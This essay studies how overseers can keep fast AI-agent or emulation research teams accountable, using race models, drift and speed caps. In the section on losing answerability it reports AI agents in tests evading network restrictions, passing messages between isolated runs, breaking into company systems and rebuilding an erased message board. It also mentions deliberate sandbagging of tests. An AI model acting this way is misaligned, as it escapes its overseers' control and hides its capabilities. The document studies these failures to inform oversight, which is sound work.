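# How to keep accelerated research teams answerable to slower publics

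## Fast research teams and the slower people they answer to

An accelerated research team is a group whose members think and work many times faster than ordinary people. The members might be emulations, which are software copies of particular human minds made from brain scans, or AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Nobody has built a human emulation yet, but groups of AI agents already do some research. Either kind of team works on behalf of a public that lives at normal speed. An overseer, such as a board, regulator or ministry, acts for that public when someone has to question or halt the team's work. Keeping the team answerable is difficult mostly because the overseer is also made up of ordinary people, who read, argue and vote no faster than anyone else.

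### Why anyone wants a faster team

David Dalrymple, a researcher who usually goes by davidad, proposed a concrete plan at a workshop on brain emulation for scanning and "uploading" a human brain if advanced AI is only about a decade away. *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023) describes the plan, which he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. jacobjacob, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) went through it with him in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

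The host of that conversation, jacobjacob, explained the appeal of uploading. People who worry about AI usually want either to slow AI development down or to make alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) more productive. Uploading seemed to offer a third option, which was to "simply" run the alignment researchers faster. The host also thought an upload might come with a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model, because it started out as a person.

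*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that if one could scan a person and run a faster copy, the copy would prove that a more capable agent can share a less capable one's aims almost perfectly. The post concedes that the copy might plausibly scheme against its original, for instance if the original forced it to work constantly. Trust in the copy therefore depends on what happens to it after the scan as well as on who was scanned.

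Dalrymple holds that a scan must record the brain's wiring and the density of many kinds of protein in the cell membranes, since those proteins govern how each neuron responds. His preferred method swells the tissue elevenfold in each dimension so that light microscopes can see the details, which turns a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres into about 1.9 cubic metres of material. Imaging that in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-ray beamlines might do it for $3 billion, but X-ray imaging can distinguish very few proteins. He put the chance that the membrane proteins would block the plan at about 70%.

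Even a successful scan might produce an upload that is little use as a researcher, however fast it runs, because it can't retain its results. jacobjacob recalled Dalrymple saying that the upload could be unable to form new memories, like the patient H.M., if the software left out the way connections between neurons change.

### Where the technology stands

Three years later, the obstacles look much the same. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder (2026) estimates that one human emulation would use 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about 5 times real time.

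Speed is limited by the need to keep the chips in step. The simulation has to update every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before any of them starts the next. That allows 100 microseconds per update at real time, and 100/*N* at *N* times real time. On a fleet of 20,000 chips, the computation alone takes about 11 microseconds. At 5 times real time, the chips have 20 microseconds, which leaves enough time to exchange signals. At 10 times, they have 10 microseconds, less than the computation alone takes. At 100 times, they have 1 microsecond, about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return, and adding chips does not help. These are rough estimates for a machine that nobody has built, and djbinder relied heavily on an AI model to produce them, so the figure of 5 could be well off. But it would have to be too low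 by a factor of 20 for emulations on present hardware to reach 100 times real time.

Cost supports the same conclusion. An emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at 1 to 5 times real time, so an hour of its work costs $8,000 to $40,000, compared with roughly $200 for a senior professional. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

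Brain emulation is a long way off. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades without producing a faithful emulation. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, but at the time of the report it had not released the new part of the work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

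Max Schons, who co-wrote that report, is among the optimists. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. He guesses the late 2040s, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. He took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but says he is now less certain of that rationale because AI has moved so fast.

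The accelerated teams that exist today are groups of AI agents. Emulations are still easier to reason about, because we can compare a copied person's values and history with the original's.

### Two clocks

The speed-up factor, written *s*, is the number of days of work or experience that a team gets through in one calendar day. Calendar time is what the public's clocks show. Subjective time is time as the team lives it:

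subjective time = *s* × calendar time

| Calendar time | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 10 days | 100 days (over 3 months) | 1,000 days (2.7 years) |
| 1 month (30 days) | 300 days (10 months) | 3,000 days (8.2 years) | 30,000 days (82 years) |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

A legislature that goes home for a month comes back, at *s* = 100, to a team eight years older.

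Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, works through a similar case using a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for every day outside (*s* = 365). A web page that takes one second to load outside would take more than six minutes for the people inside. The wait for an overseer's answer would lengthen in the same proportion. Gwern also points out that emulations, unlike people in such a room, can turn to another task while they wait or slow themselves to real time. They also do not age, so a long project has no natural end.

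The factor *s* applies only to what the team can do in its own heads or on its own computers. Gwern invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about tasks that one can speed up only in part. If a share *p* of a project runs *s* times faster and the rest has to happen in the outside world at the usual pace, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a tenth of the work consists of laboratory experiments, a team at *s* = 100 finishes about 9.2 times faster than an ordinary one, and a team at *s* = 1,000 only about 9.9 times faster. Drug trials will stay slow whoever runs them. Mathematics and software depend much less on the outside world, so teams in those fields can come close to the full speedup.

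A thousand AI agents that divide a job among themselves may finish in a day what would take one person years, but each agent has only a day's experience of the work. The group can therefore get far ahead of its overseer even though the agents have had little time to change their views.

### How a team stops being answerable

A team is answerable to its public when an overseer has the power to detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the work and reverse it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists these powers for AI laboratories. It calls them "control" and uses "answerability" for the narrower duty to explain and justify what one has done. That duty is too weak for accelerated teams, because a team could give a full and honest account of something it finished three years ago by its own clock.

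Two of their conditions matter a great deal when research moves fast. The overseer must be able to act while action can still change the outcome. The overseer must also be able to prevent decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a discovery.

A team can become less answerable through drift, a gradual change in its values or beliefs away from those of the public it serves. At *s* = 100, a team lives through a century in a calendar year, mostly in its own company. Gwern observes that researchers cut off from outside criticism easily pursue dead ends, and that working in a group does not solve this because groups fall into groupthink. Emulations can also drift because of errors in their software. djbinder notes that slightly wrong rules for how synapses change over time would probably leave a person recognisable but alter how they learn, their emotional balance and their personality,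 much as long-term use of a drug can.

No one knows how much a mind would drift over a subjective century, because no mind has lived through one in such conditions. Drift is hard to police because the public wants the team to change its beliefs, which is the point of paying for research. An overseer who hears a surprising conclusion has to decide whether the team has discovered something or drifted, and the people who understand the question best are the team's own members. Overseers will first become less able to detect drift, and soon after less able to challenge it, because outside objections will sound more and more naive to people who have spent decades on the subject.

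A team can also finish consequential work before anyone is able to react. Even a loyal team whose values have not changed could do this by accident. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case from 2026 that shows how slowly people can react. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that the company meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. OpenAI then erased the agents' message board and rebuilt the service behind it. A few days after the tests restarted, the agents had a replacement board running.

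Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay at about two months, inside a single laboratory with full access to its own systems. Their warning against inferring a general ratio from one incident seems right. But the engineers had the evidence and still needed weeks to see its significance, and it's hard to see why a faster team would shorten that time. At *s* = 100, a team would do more than sixteen years of work in two calendar months.

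Organisations will also sometimes leave their overseers behind deliberately. As tools get faster and people do not, the human part of any joint task takes up a growing share of the time, until it accounts for nearly all of it. Gwern argues that competition then gives everyone a reason to remove the human. An organisation under pressure may well see its overseer as the cause of delay.

The two failures also make each other worse. When an overseer takes longer to make a decision so that they can catch signs of drift, a team that keeps running has more time to drift.

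### Five commitments and one example

Five kinds of commitment might keep such a team answerable. A speed cap limits how fast the team may run or how fast its research may advance. A mandated synchronization point is a stop imposed from outside, where work waits until the overseer has decided. A check-in is a report or stop that the team has promised in advance. Rotation returns members to normal speed after a fixed term, and emulations could also be restarted from an earlier saved copy. Enforcement by a dominant coalition relies on states or organisations that are together strong enough to stop anyone who breaks the rules. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario described by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China form such a coalition and strike a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capability.

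Each of the five commitments has to work even if somebody else declines to sign. One example, with invented numbers, lets readers compare them. A team runs at *s* = 100. Its overseer needs 14 calendar days to reach a decision, which is quick for a public body and several times faster than OpenAI's engineers were in 2026. The team has a lead of 60 calendar days over an equally fast rival. The rival is unbound, meaning it has accepted none of the five commitments. On djbinder's figures, no emulation could run this fast on present chips, so the members are either AI agents or emulations on hardware that does not exist yet.

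In the 14 days the overseer takes to decide, the team can do 1,400 days of work, or 3.8 years' worth. Its 60-day lead equals 6,000 days of work, a little over 16 years. If the team carries on while the overseer deliberates, the decision may concern work that the team has long since built on. If the team waits, its rival closes 14 days of the 60-day lead.

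## Measuring what restraint costs against a rival

The 60-day lead in the example works like a budget. It pays for four 14-day stops, with 4 days left over. A fifth puts the rival 10 days ahead, which at *s* = 100 means 1,000 days of work. After *n* stops of *d* days each, a lead of *L* days has shrunk to

remaining lead = *L* − *n* × *d*

Running slowly also uses up a team's lead. A team working at half its rival's speed loses half a day of lead every calendar day, so a 60-day lead would last 120 days.

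The sum is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*, and rivals have reasons to hide how far along they are. If the true lead is 40 days, the third stop already puts the rival ahead.

The budget also leaves out how much the lead is worth. Losing the lead matters far more if the first team to finish takes everything than if second place is nearly as good. The budget assumes, too, that the rival moves at a constant speed, but a real rival might slow down on seeing the leader stop, or speed up because it now has a chance. Several models of technology races are designed to account for both factors.

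### A leader that spends its lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest models, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

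A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster. The maximum *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a team gains more from cutting precautions than from skill.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own) when the gain equals the cost:

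*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Suppose instead that everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The lead again acts as a budget for safety. At full enmity (*e* = 1) the leader uses its whole lead on precautions, and if it has no lead it takes none.

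With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse because some teams learn that they have a lot to gain from cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and so will a leader that can see a rival close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always the safest in this model. Knowing only their own capability can make teams safer than knowing every team's, but the reverse can be true when enmity and *μ* are both low.

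Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model leaves out the main benefit of publishing progress, so these results are weaker evidence against commitments to publish than they seem. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and can't change it, so no team can see another keep a promise and respond in kind.

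### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of a race between three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

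A lab that goes slower has learned more about safety by the time its systems become dangerous. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But the slower lab also spends more months with dangerous systems, so delay helps only if the learning outweighs the extra exposure. Without any safety learning, delay makes matters worse at every research share in Gan's calibration.

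A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize, worth 3*B* in the main case. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 1.08, and a year's head start by 2.5.

The next step is to work out when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the amount by which that month reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk rates over the whole takeoff. (A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−*H*.) Delay is worthwhile if the value of a month is at least as high as a hurdle:

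hurdle under a common rule = *r*

hurdle for a racing lab = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake.

The term *N* × *r* comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that slows down alone bears the whole burden of the delay but removes only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the industry's total. The last term comes from the contest, since each month of delay shifts some of the lab's odds of winning to the other labs. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so their odds don't change.

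With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the hurdle under a common rule is 0.25% a month. For a racing lab it is 8.3%, or 33 times as high, and the contest supplies 7.5 points of that. The outcomes differ accordingly:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
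| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, labs almost halt capability research and rely on growth in their compute to advance over nearly six years. A public that would accept only one year of delay gets about two-fifths of the benefit.

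Gan also finds that if all labs published every capability finding at once, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. This may not suit accelerated teams, since no overseer can take back a published discovery.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one lab to a low research share and lets the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three kept to that share | Part of the common rule's gain |
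| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that nearly stops on its own gets a little over a quarter of the safety that the same rule would bring if every lab followed it. That is more than critics of unilateral pauses might expect, but the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%, because it arrives after 69 months and its rivals arrive after about 20.

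Gan's payoff formula also shows how strong the temptation to break a commitment is. These are the payoffs with the basic business *B* counted as 1:

| | Each lab that keeps the rule | Each lab that races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three keep it | 1.59 | – |
| Two keep it and one races at 50% | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| One keeps it and two race at 35% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three race at 50% | – | 0.48 |

When everyone keeps the rule, a lab can raise its payoff by about 40% by breaking it, even allowing for the extra chance of destroying itself. A lab that is the only one to keep the rule does about a fifth worse than if it had raced with the others, while its rivals do twice as well as before. All of them would be more than three times better off under the common rule than in the race. These payoffs exclude the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

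A voluntary pact on audits, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not limit the speed of research, so competition with rivals remains as much of an obstacle to restraint as before.

### How much of this is the contest?

Someone designing a commitment may want to know whether to target the prize or the hazard externality. Gan removes each, and the answer depends heavily on which goes first.

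Removing the contest closes more of the gap between racing and the common rule if it happens before each lab has to count all of the hazard that its own research adds. If the prize first stops depending on speed, labs cut capability research to 0.33% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If labs first have to count the hazard, research falls to 3.1% of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 33%, with the contest still running. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

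The contest and the lab's undercounting of its own hazard multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as though every private gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Removing either force therefore closes most of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed last, for an average of 44%.

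### Where the numbers come from

None of the main inputs was measured. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the source of the 18 months, the 75%, the number of labs and the assumption that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%. The example's figures are judgments. Gan uses the 40% to estimate the value of a month of safety research. The prize's share and the discount rate are also assumptions.

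Gan also takes the speed of the race as an input, assuming that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research and then choosing the contest sensitivity *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore doesn't predict that labs will race this fast. It implies that if they do, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain why.

No value of *κ* works if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, or if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%. The takeoff condition matters most for accelerated teams. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, which makes each month more dangerous, so delay reduces the risk by less. At 50% research, the extra exposure from a month's delay adds 2.6 points of hazard in an 18-month takeoff and 6.4 points in a 9-month one, while the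 extra safety knowledge removes about 11 points in both.

If *κ* stays at 0.075, labs in the model still race in the short takeoffs, and they race harder. With takeoffs of 9 or 12 months, they put all the compute they can into capability research. So the failure to fit shows that the 50% figure can't be right for fast teams, not that those teams would restrain themselves.

A month's head start would surely count for far more between two teams at *s* = 100 than the same *κ* of 0.075 a month implies, because Gan fitted *κ* to labs that take 18 months over the whole takeoff. With the fitted value, a 60-day lead gives the leader of a two-team contest a 54% chance of winning, and a fifth stop would lower that to 49%. On those terms, the team should take every stop its overseer asks for. The pressure on the commitment depends on the value of *κ* for teams at *s* = 100, which nobody knows.

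### When rivals can watch each other

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and never revise it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold advances at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. "Pacing" means keeping level with the threshold.

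A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level at the threshold will not pace forever. Racing is the equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
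- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed that a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. A firm gains the full *α* from each extra unit of its own capability if its rival's course is fixed, but only *α* − *β* per unit if both firms race, because the rival's progress reduces its profit. It therefore takes more danger to rule out racing than to make pacing possible.

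The middle range is the most relevant to commitments, because there each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is one half, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The firm slightly ahead could slow until its rival catches up. Slowing is the better choice if the rival would then pace as well. If the rival will race regardless, slowing gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its present profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to rule out restraint against such a rival.

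Whether a promise to pace holds also depends on how quickly a rival detects a breach. A firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. If the hazard is high enough, pacing holds for any *L*. In the middle range of hazard it holds only if *L* stays below a limit, and when the hazard is low it does not hold at all.

In the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that jumps to 0.9 above the threshold and stays there, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable detection lag of about 0.6 time units. One unit is the time in which a racing firm would multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival stood still. If the hazard jumps only to 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 units. So a detection delay that is harmless to an agreement when racing is very dangerous can make the agreement fail when racing is only moderately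 dangerous.

This reverses the lesson about information from *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learned about each other's strength but could only gamble on that knowledge. Here, each team learns what the other is doing and can respond. For a team that makes commitments, publishing evidence of compliance seems better than publishing a detailed account of its lead, although the two will be hard to separate in practice.

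In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If the delay in finding out is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

They then add doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. When firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Quicker detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second. Even faster detection makes stopping first safe again. The mere suspicion that a rival is unbound may therefore keep everyone else from stopping, even before such a rival exists.

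### Disagreement about how rivals respond

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one firm acting alone. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, firms divide a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. The paper's abstract makes the more cautious claim that commitment devices improve welfare "in some environments".

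In Gan's model, when one of *N* labs slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the basic business, *B*, and speed up if it is worth less. The main case, with three labs and a prize of 3*B*, is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't respond at first. They slow from 50% to 35% only when the restrained lab nearly stops. I doubt anyone could know the size of the prize well enough to say in advance which side of the boundary a real race is on.

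Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value is negative. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

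*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which nations race at full speed despite expected losses, because they prefer a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain doom as the loser. In that region, the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect their decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, enough danger makes unconditional racing irrational.

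Races between firms and races between nations differ mostly in what happens to the loser. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns a profit, which gives it a reason to slow down that a nation expecting the winner to destroy it lacks. Warnings about danger may therefore help restrain companies but not governments that fear conquest. Assuring those governments that the loser will survive could do more to secure a commitment to restraint than another estimate of the risk.

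### Can a country with rules keep up?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, had earlier considered competition between countries in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The paper discusses groups of emulations whose members willingly accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Such a group could copy its best workers when they are freshest, delete them when they tire, and run thousands of experiments on how to improve them. Emulations that wanted to go on living would struggle to compete.

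Shulman argues that if one country bans these practices while economies double in size every few weeks, a country without the ban could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their bans to avoid that, or the country without one might spread its values to them, by force if necessary. The solution would be a "singleton", a form of global governance strong enough to control the competition.

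Simple arithmetic can test the part about speed. If the country with rules starts out *R* times as large, and the two economies double every *d*₁ weeks (with rules) and *d*₂ weeks (without), the second overtakes the first after

log₂(*R*) / (1/*d*₂ − 1/*d*₁) weeks

Suppose that the economy without rules doubles every 3 weeks:

| Doubling time with rules | Overtaken if it starts twice as large | Overtaken if it starts ten times as large |
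| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 weeks | 33 weeks | 110 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |

If a country starts ten times as large as its rival, but its rules make it double every 24 years while the rival doubles every 18 (growth of roughly 3% and 4% a year), it would stay ahead for about 240 years. If the doubling times were 4 and 3 weeks, it would stay ahead for 40 weeks. The rules slow growth by the same proportion in both cases, but in the fast case a legislature would hardly have time to notice that the lead was shrinking.

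So the argument holds if the rules slow growth, but it is much weaker if they cause a one-off loss. Shulman makes a similar distinction between benefits. Using fresh copies of the best workers might raise output by a fixed multiple, while experiments that improve the workers build on each other. A rule that halves output once, without affecting growth, sets a country with a 3-week doubling time back by 3 weeks, whereas a rule that slows improvement sets it back further every week. A single 14-day stop is a one-off loss, but a permanent schedule of stops slows growth.

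The premise of doubling in weeks is the weakest part of the argument, because emulations are expensive to run on present chips and much of the work has to happen at the outside world's pace. If the economy without rules doubled every 3 years and the one with rules every 4, the larger country in the example would have 40 years to respond. The argument also depends on the country without rules obtaining enough chips, which other countries may be able to prevent.

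### Three questions for every commitment

The speed a team loses by keeping the commitment should be measured in calendar days of lead, with one-off losses counted separately from recurring ones. A team with a 60-day lead can stop once for 14 days and stay ahead without any cooperation from its rival, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for 14 days every month for half a year.

A rival will match restraint only if it can tell that the restraint is real, and outsiders must be able to detect a breach before the cheater can build up much of an advantage.

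If one rival refuses to comply, some commitments lose all their value and others lose only part of it. In Gan's model, if two labs keep the common rule and the third races on at 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 40%, roughly halfway between 5.8% with full compliance and 75% in an open race.

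## Setting a speed cap

A speed cap costs a team part of its lead every day, so a rival that ignores the cap will eventually overtake it. If the rival works at speed *s* and the team has promised to go no faster than *c*, a lead of *L* calendar days lasts

*L* / (1 − *c*/*s*) days

With the running example's *s* = 100 and *L* = 60, different caps give these results:

| Team's cap | How long the lead lasts | Work the team does in a 14-day review |
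| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 600 days | 1,260 days (3.5 years) |
| 50 | 120 days | 700 days (1.9 years) |
| 10 | 67 days | 140 days |
| 0 (a full stop) | 60 days | none |

A cap of 10 sets the team back almost as much as stopping altogether. The team could tolerate a cap of 90, but it would hardly help the overseer, because each decision would still arrive three and a half years late by the team's clock.

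A speed cap slows research less when the work depends on the outside world. If a tenth of the work consists of laboratory experiments, cutting the team's thinking speed from 100 to 10 times normal slows the whole project only from 9.2 to 5.3 times normal. Against an uncapped rival with the same experiments to run, the 60-day lead would last about 141 days.

A cap could limit how fast minds run, how fast the research as a whole advances, how much computing power goes into it, how new its AI tools may be, or how much risk it creates each month. These limits differ in what an inspector has to see and in how a team could get around them.

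### The speed of each mind

The literature on emulation seems to contain no worked-out speed cap. The closest thing is the discussion of what speed would cost in *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations. Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. The brain uses a great many slow cells working in parallel, so faster electronics and more of them should speed up the whole emulation.

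The book's chapter *Scales* supports the figure of a million with two comparisons. Signals cross circuit boards between 1 million and 300 million times faster than they travel along nerve fibres. The fastest circuits also switch about 10 billion times faster than neurons, which take at least 20 milliseconds to react. A program that needed 10,000 switching cycles to simulate one firing would therefore still run a million times faster than the brain. Expensive energy or cooling would lower this limit. djbinder's estimate for present chips is far lower, at 5 times real time.

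Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that thinking twice as fast costs twice as much. If so, one mind at 100 times normal speed costs as much as ten minds at 10 times. A team that accepts a cap of 10 on each member can therefore use the money it saves to run ten times as many copies, and it loses speed only on thinking that must be done in sequence. If a tenth of the thinking is sequential, a job takes 1.9 times as long as it would without the cap, rather than 10 times, and the lead in the example lasts 127 days.

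Memory requirements make it less attractive to replace one fast emulation with many slow copies. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Ten slow copies need roughly ten times the memory of one fast one, so the more memory costs, the more a speed cap will constrain research teams.

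Speed should be easy to measure. An emulation that updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time makes 10,000 updates a second at normal speed and 100,000 at 10 times, and a meter on the hardware could count them. Spot checks could miss brief bursts of speed, which Hanson thinks might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the heat, but a running total would catch them. The inspector would also have to find all the hardware and count the copies.

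If a team makes up for this cap by running more copies, its members still have less time to drift, because they live through 10 years in a calendar year instead of 100. But the overseer still faces nearly as much new work. AI agents already divide jobs among thousands of copies, so limiting each agent's speed would barely slow the research.

### The speed-up of the whole project

A limit on the project's overall speed-up would close the loophole for copies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a hypothetical US government project set a hard limit on how much its own AI systems may speed up development. If automated research made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours, or more, to review it. The proposal gives no figure for the limit.

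The argument does suggest how to find a cap. If people need *h* hours to review what a team produces in a month at normal speed, and the overseer has *H* hours of reviewers' time a month, the speed-up should not exceed *H*/*h*. An overseer with 20 reviewers for work that would normally occupy 2 can allow a speed-up of 10. For a speed-up of 100, it would need 200 reviewers.

That speed is the most the overseer should allow, because many reviewers working at once can't always replace one reviewer working longer. Thirty people can't read one long proof in a thirtieth of the time, and if each reads a thirtieth of the work, nobody has seen how the parts fit together. The overseer could use AI reviewers, but people would then need a way to check those reviewers too.

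Nobody can observe a speed-up directly, because it is a comparison with how long the same research would have taken otherwise, but an inspector could measure how quickly the resulting AI systems improve. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, suggests tracking a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make cheating harder. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Teams working on mathematics or philosophy have no comparable index.

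### The share of computing power

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for slowing American AI companies and would generally start with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that no chips are training or improving models. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

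A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check that the customers' share is really used for customers. Otherwise, a company could have an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

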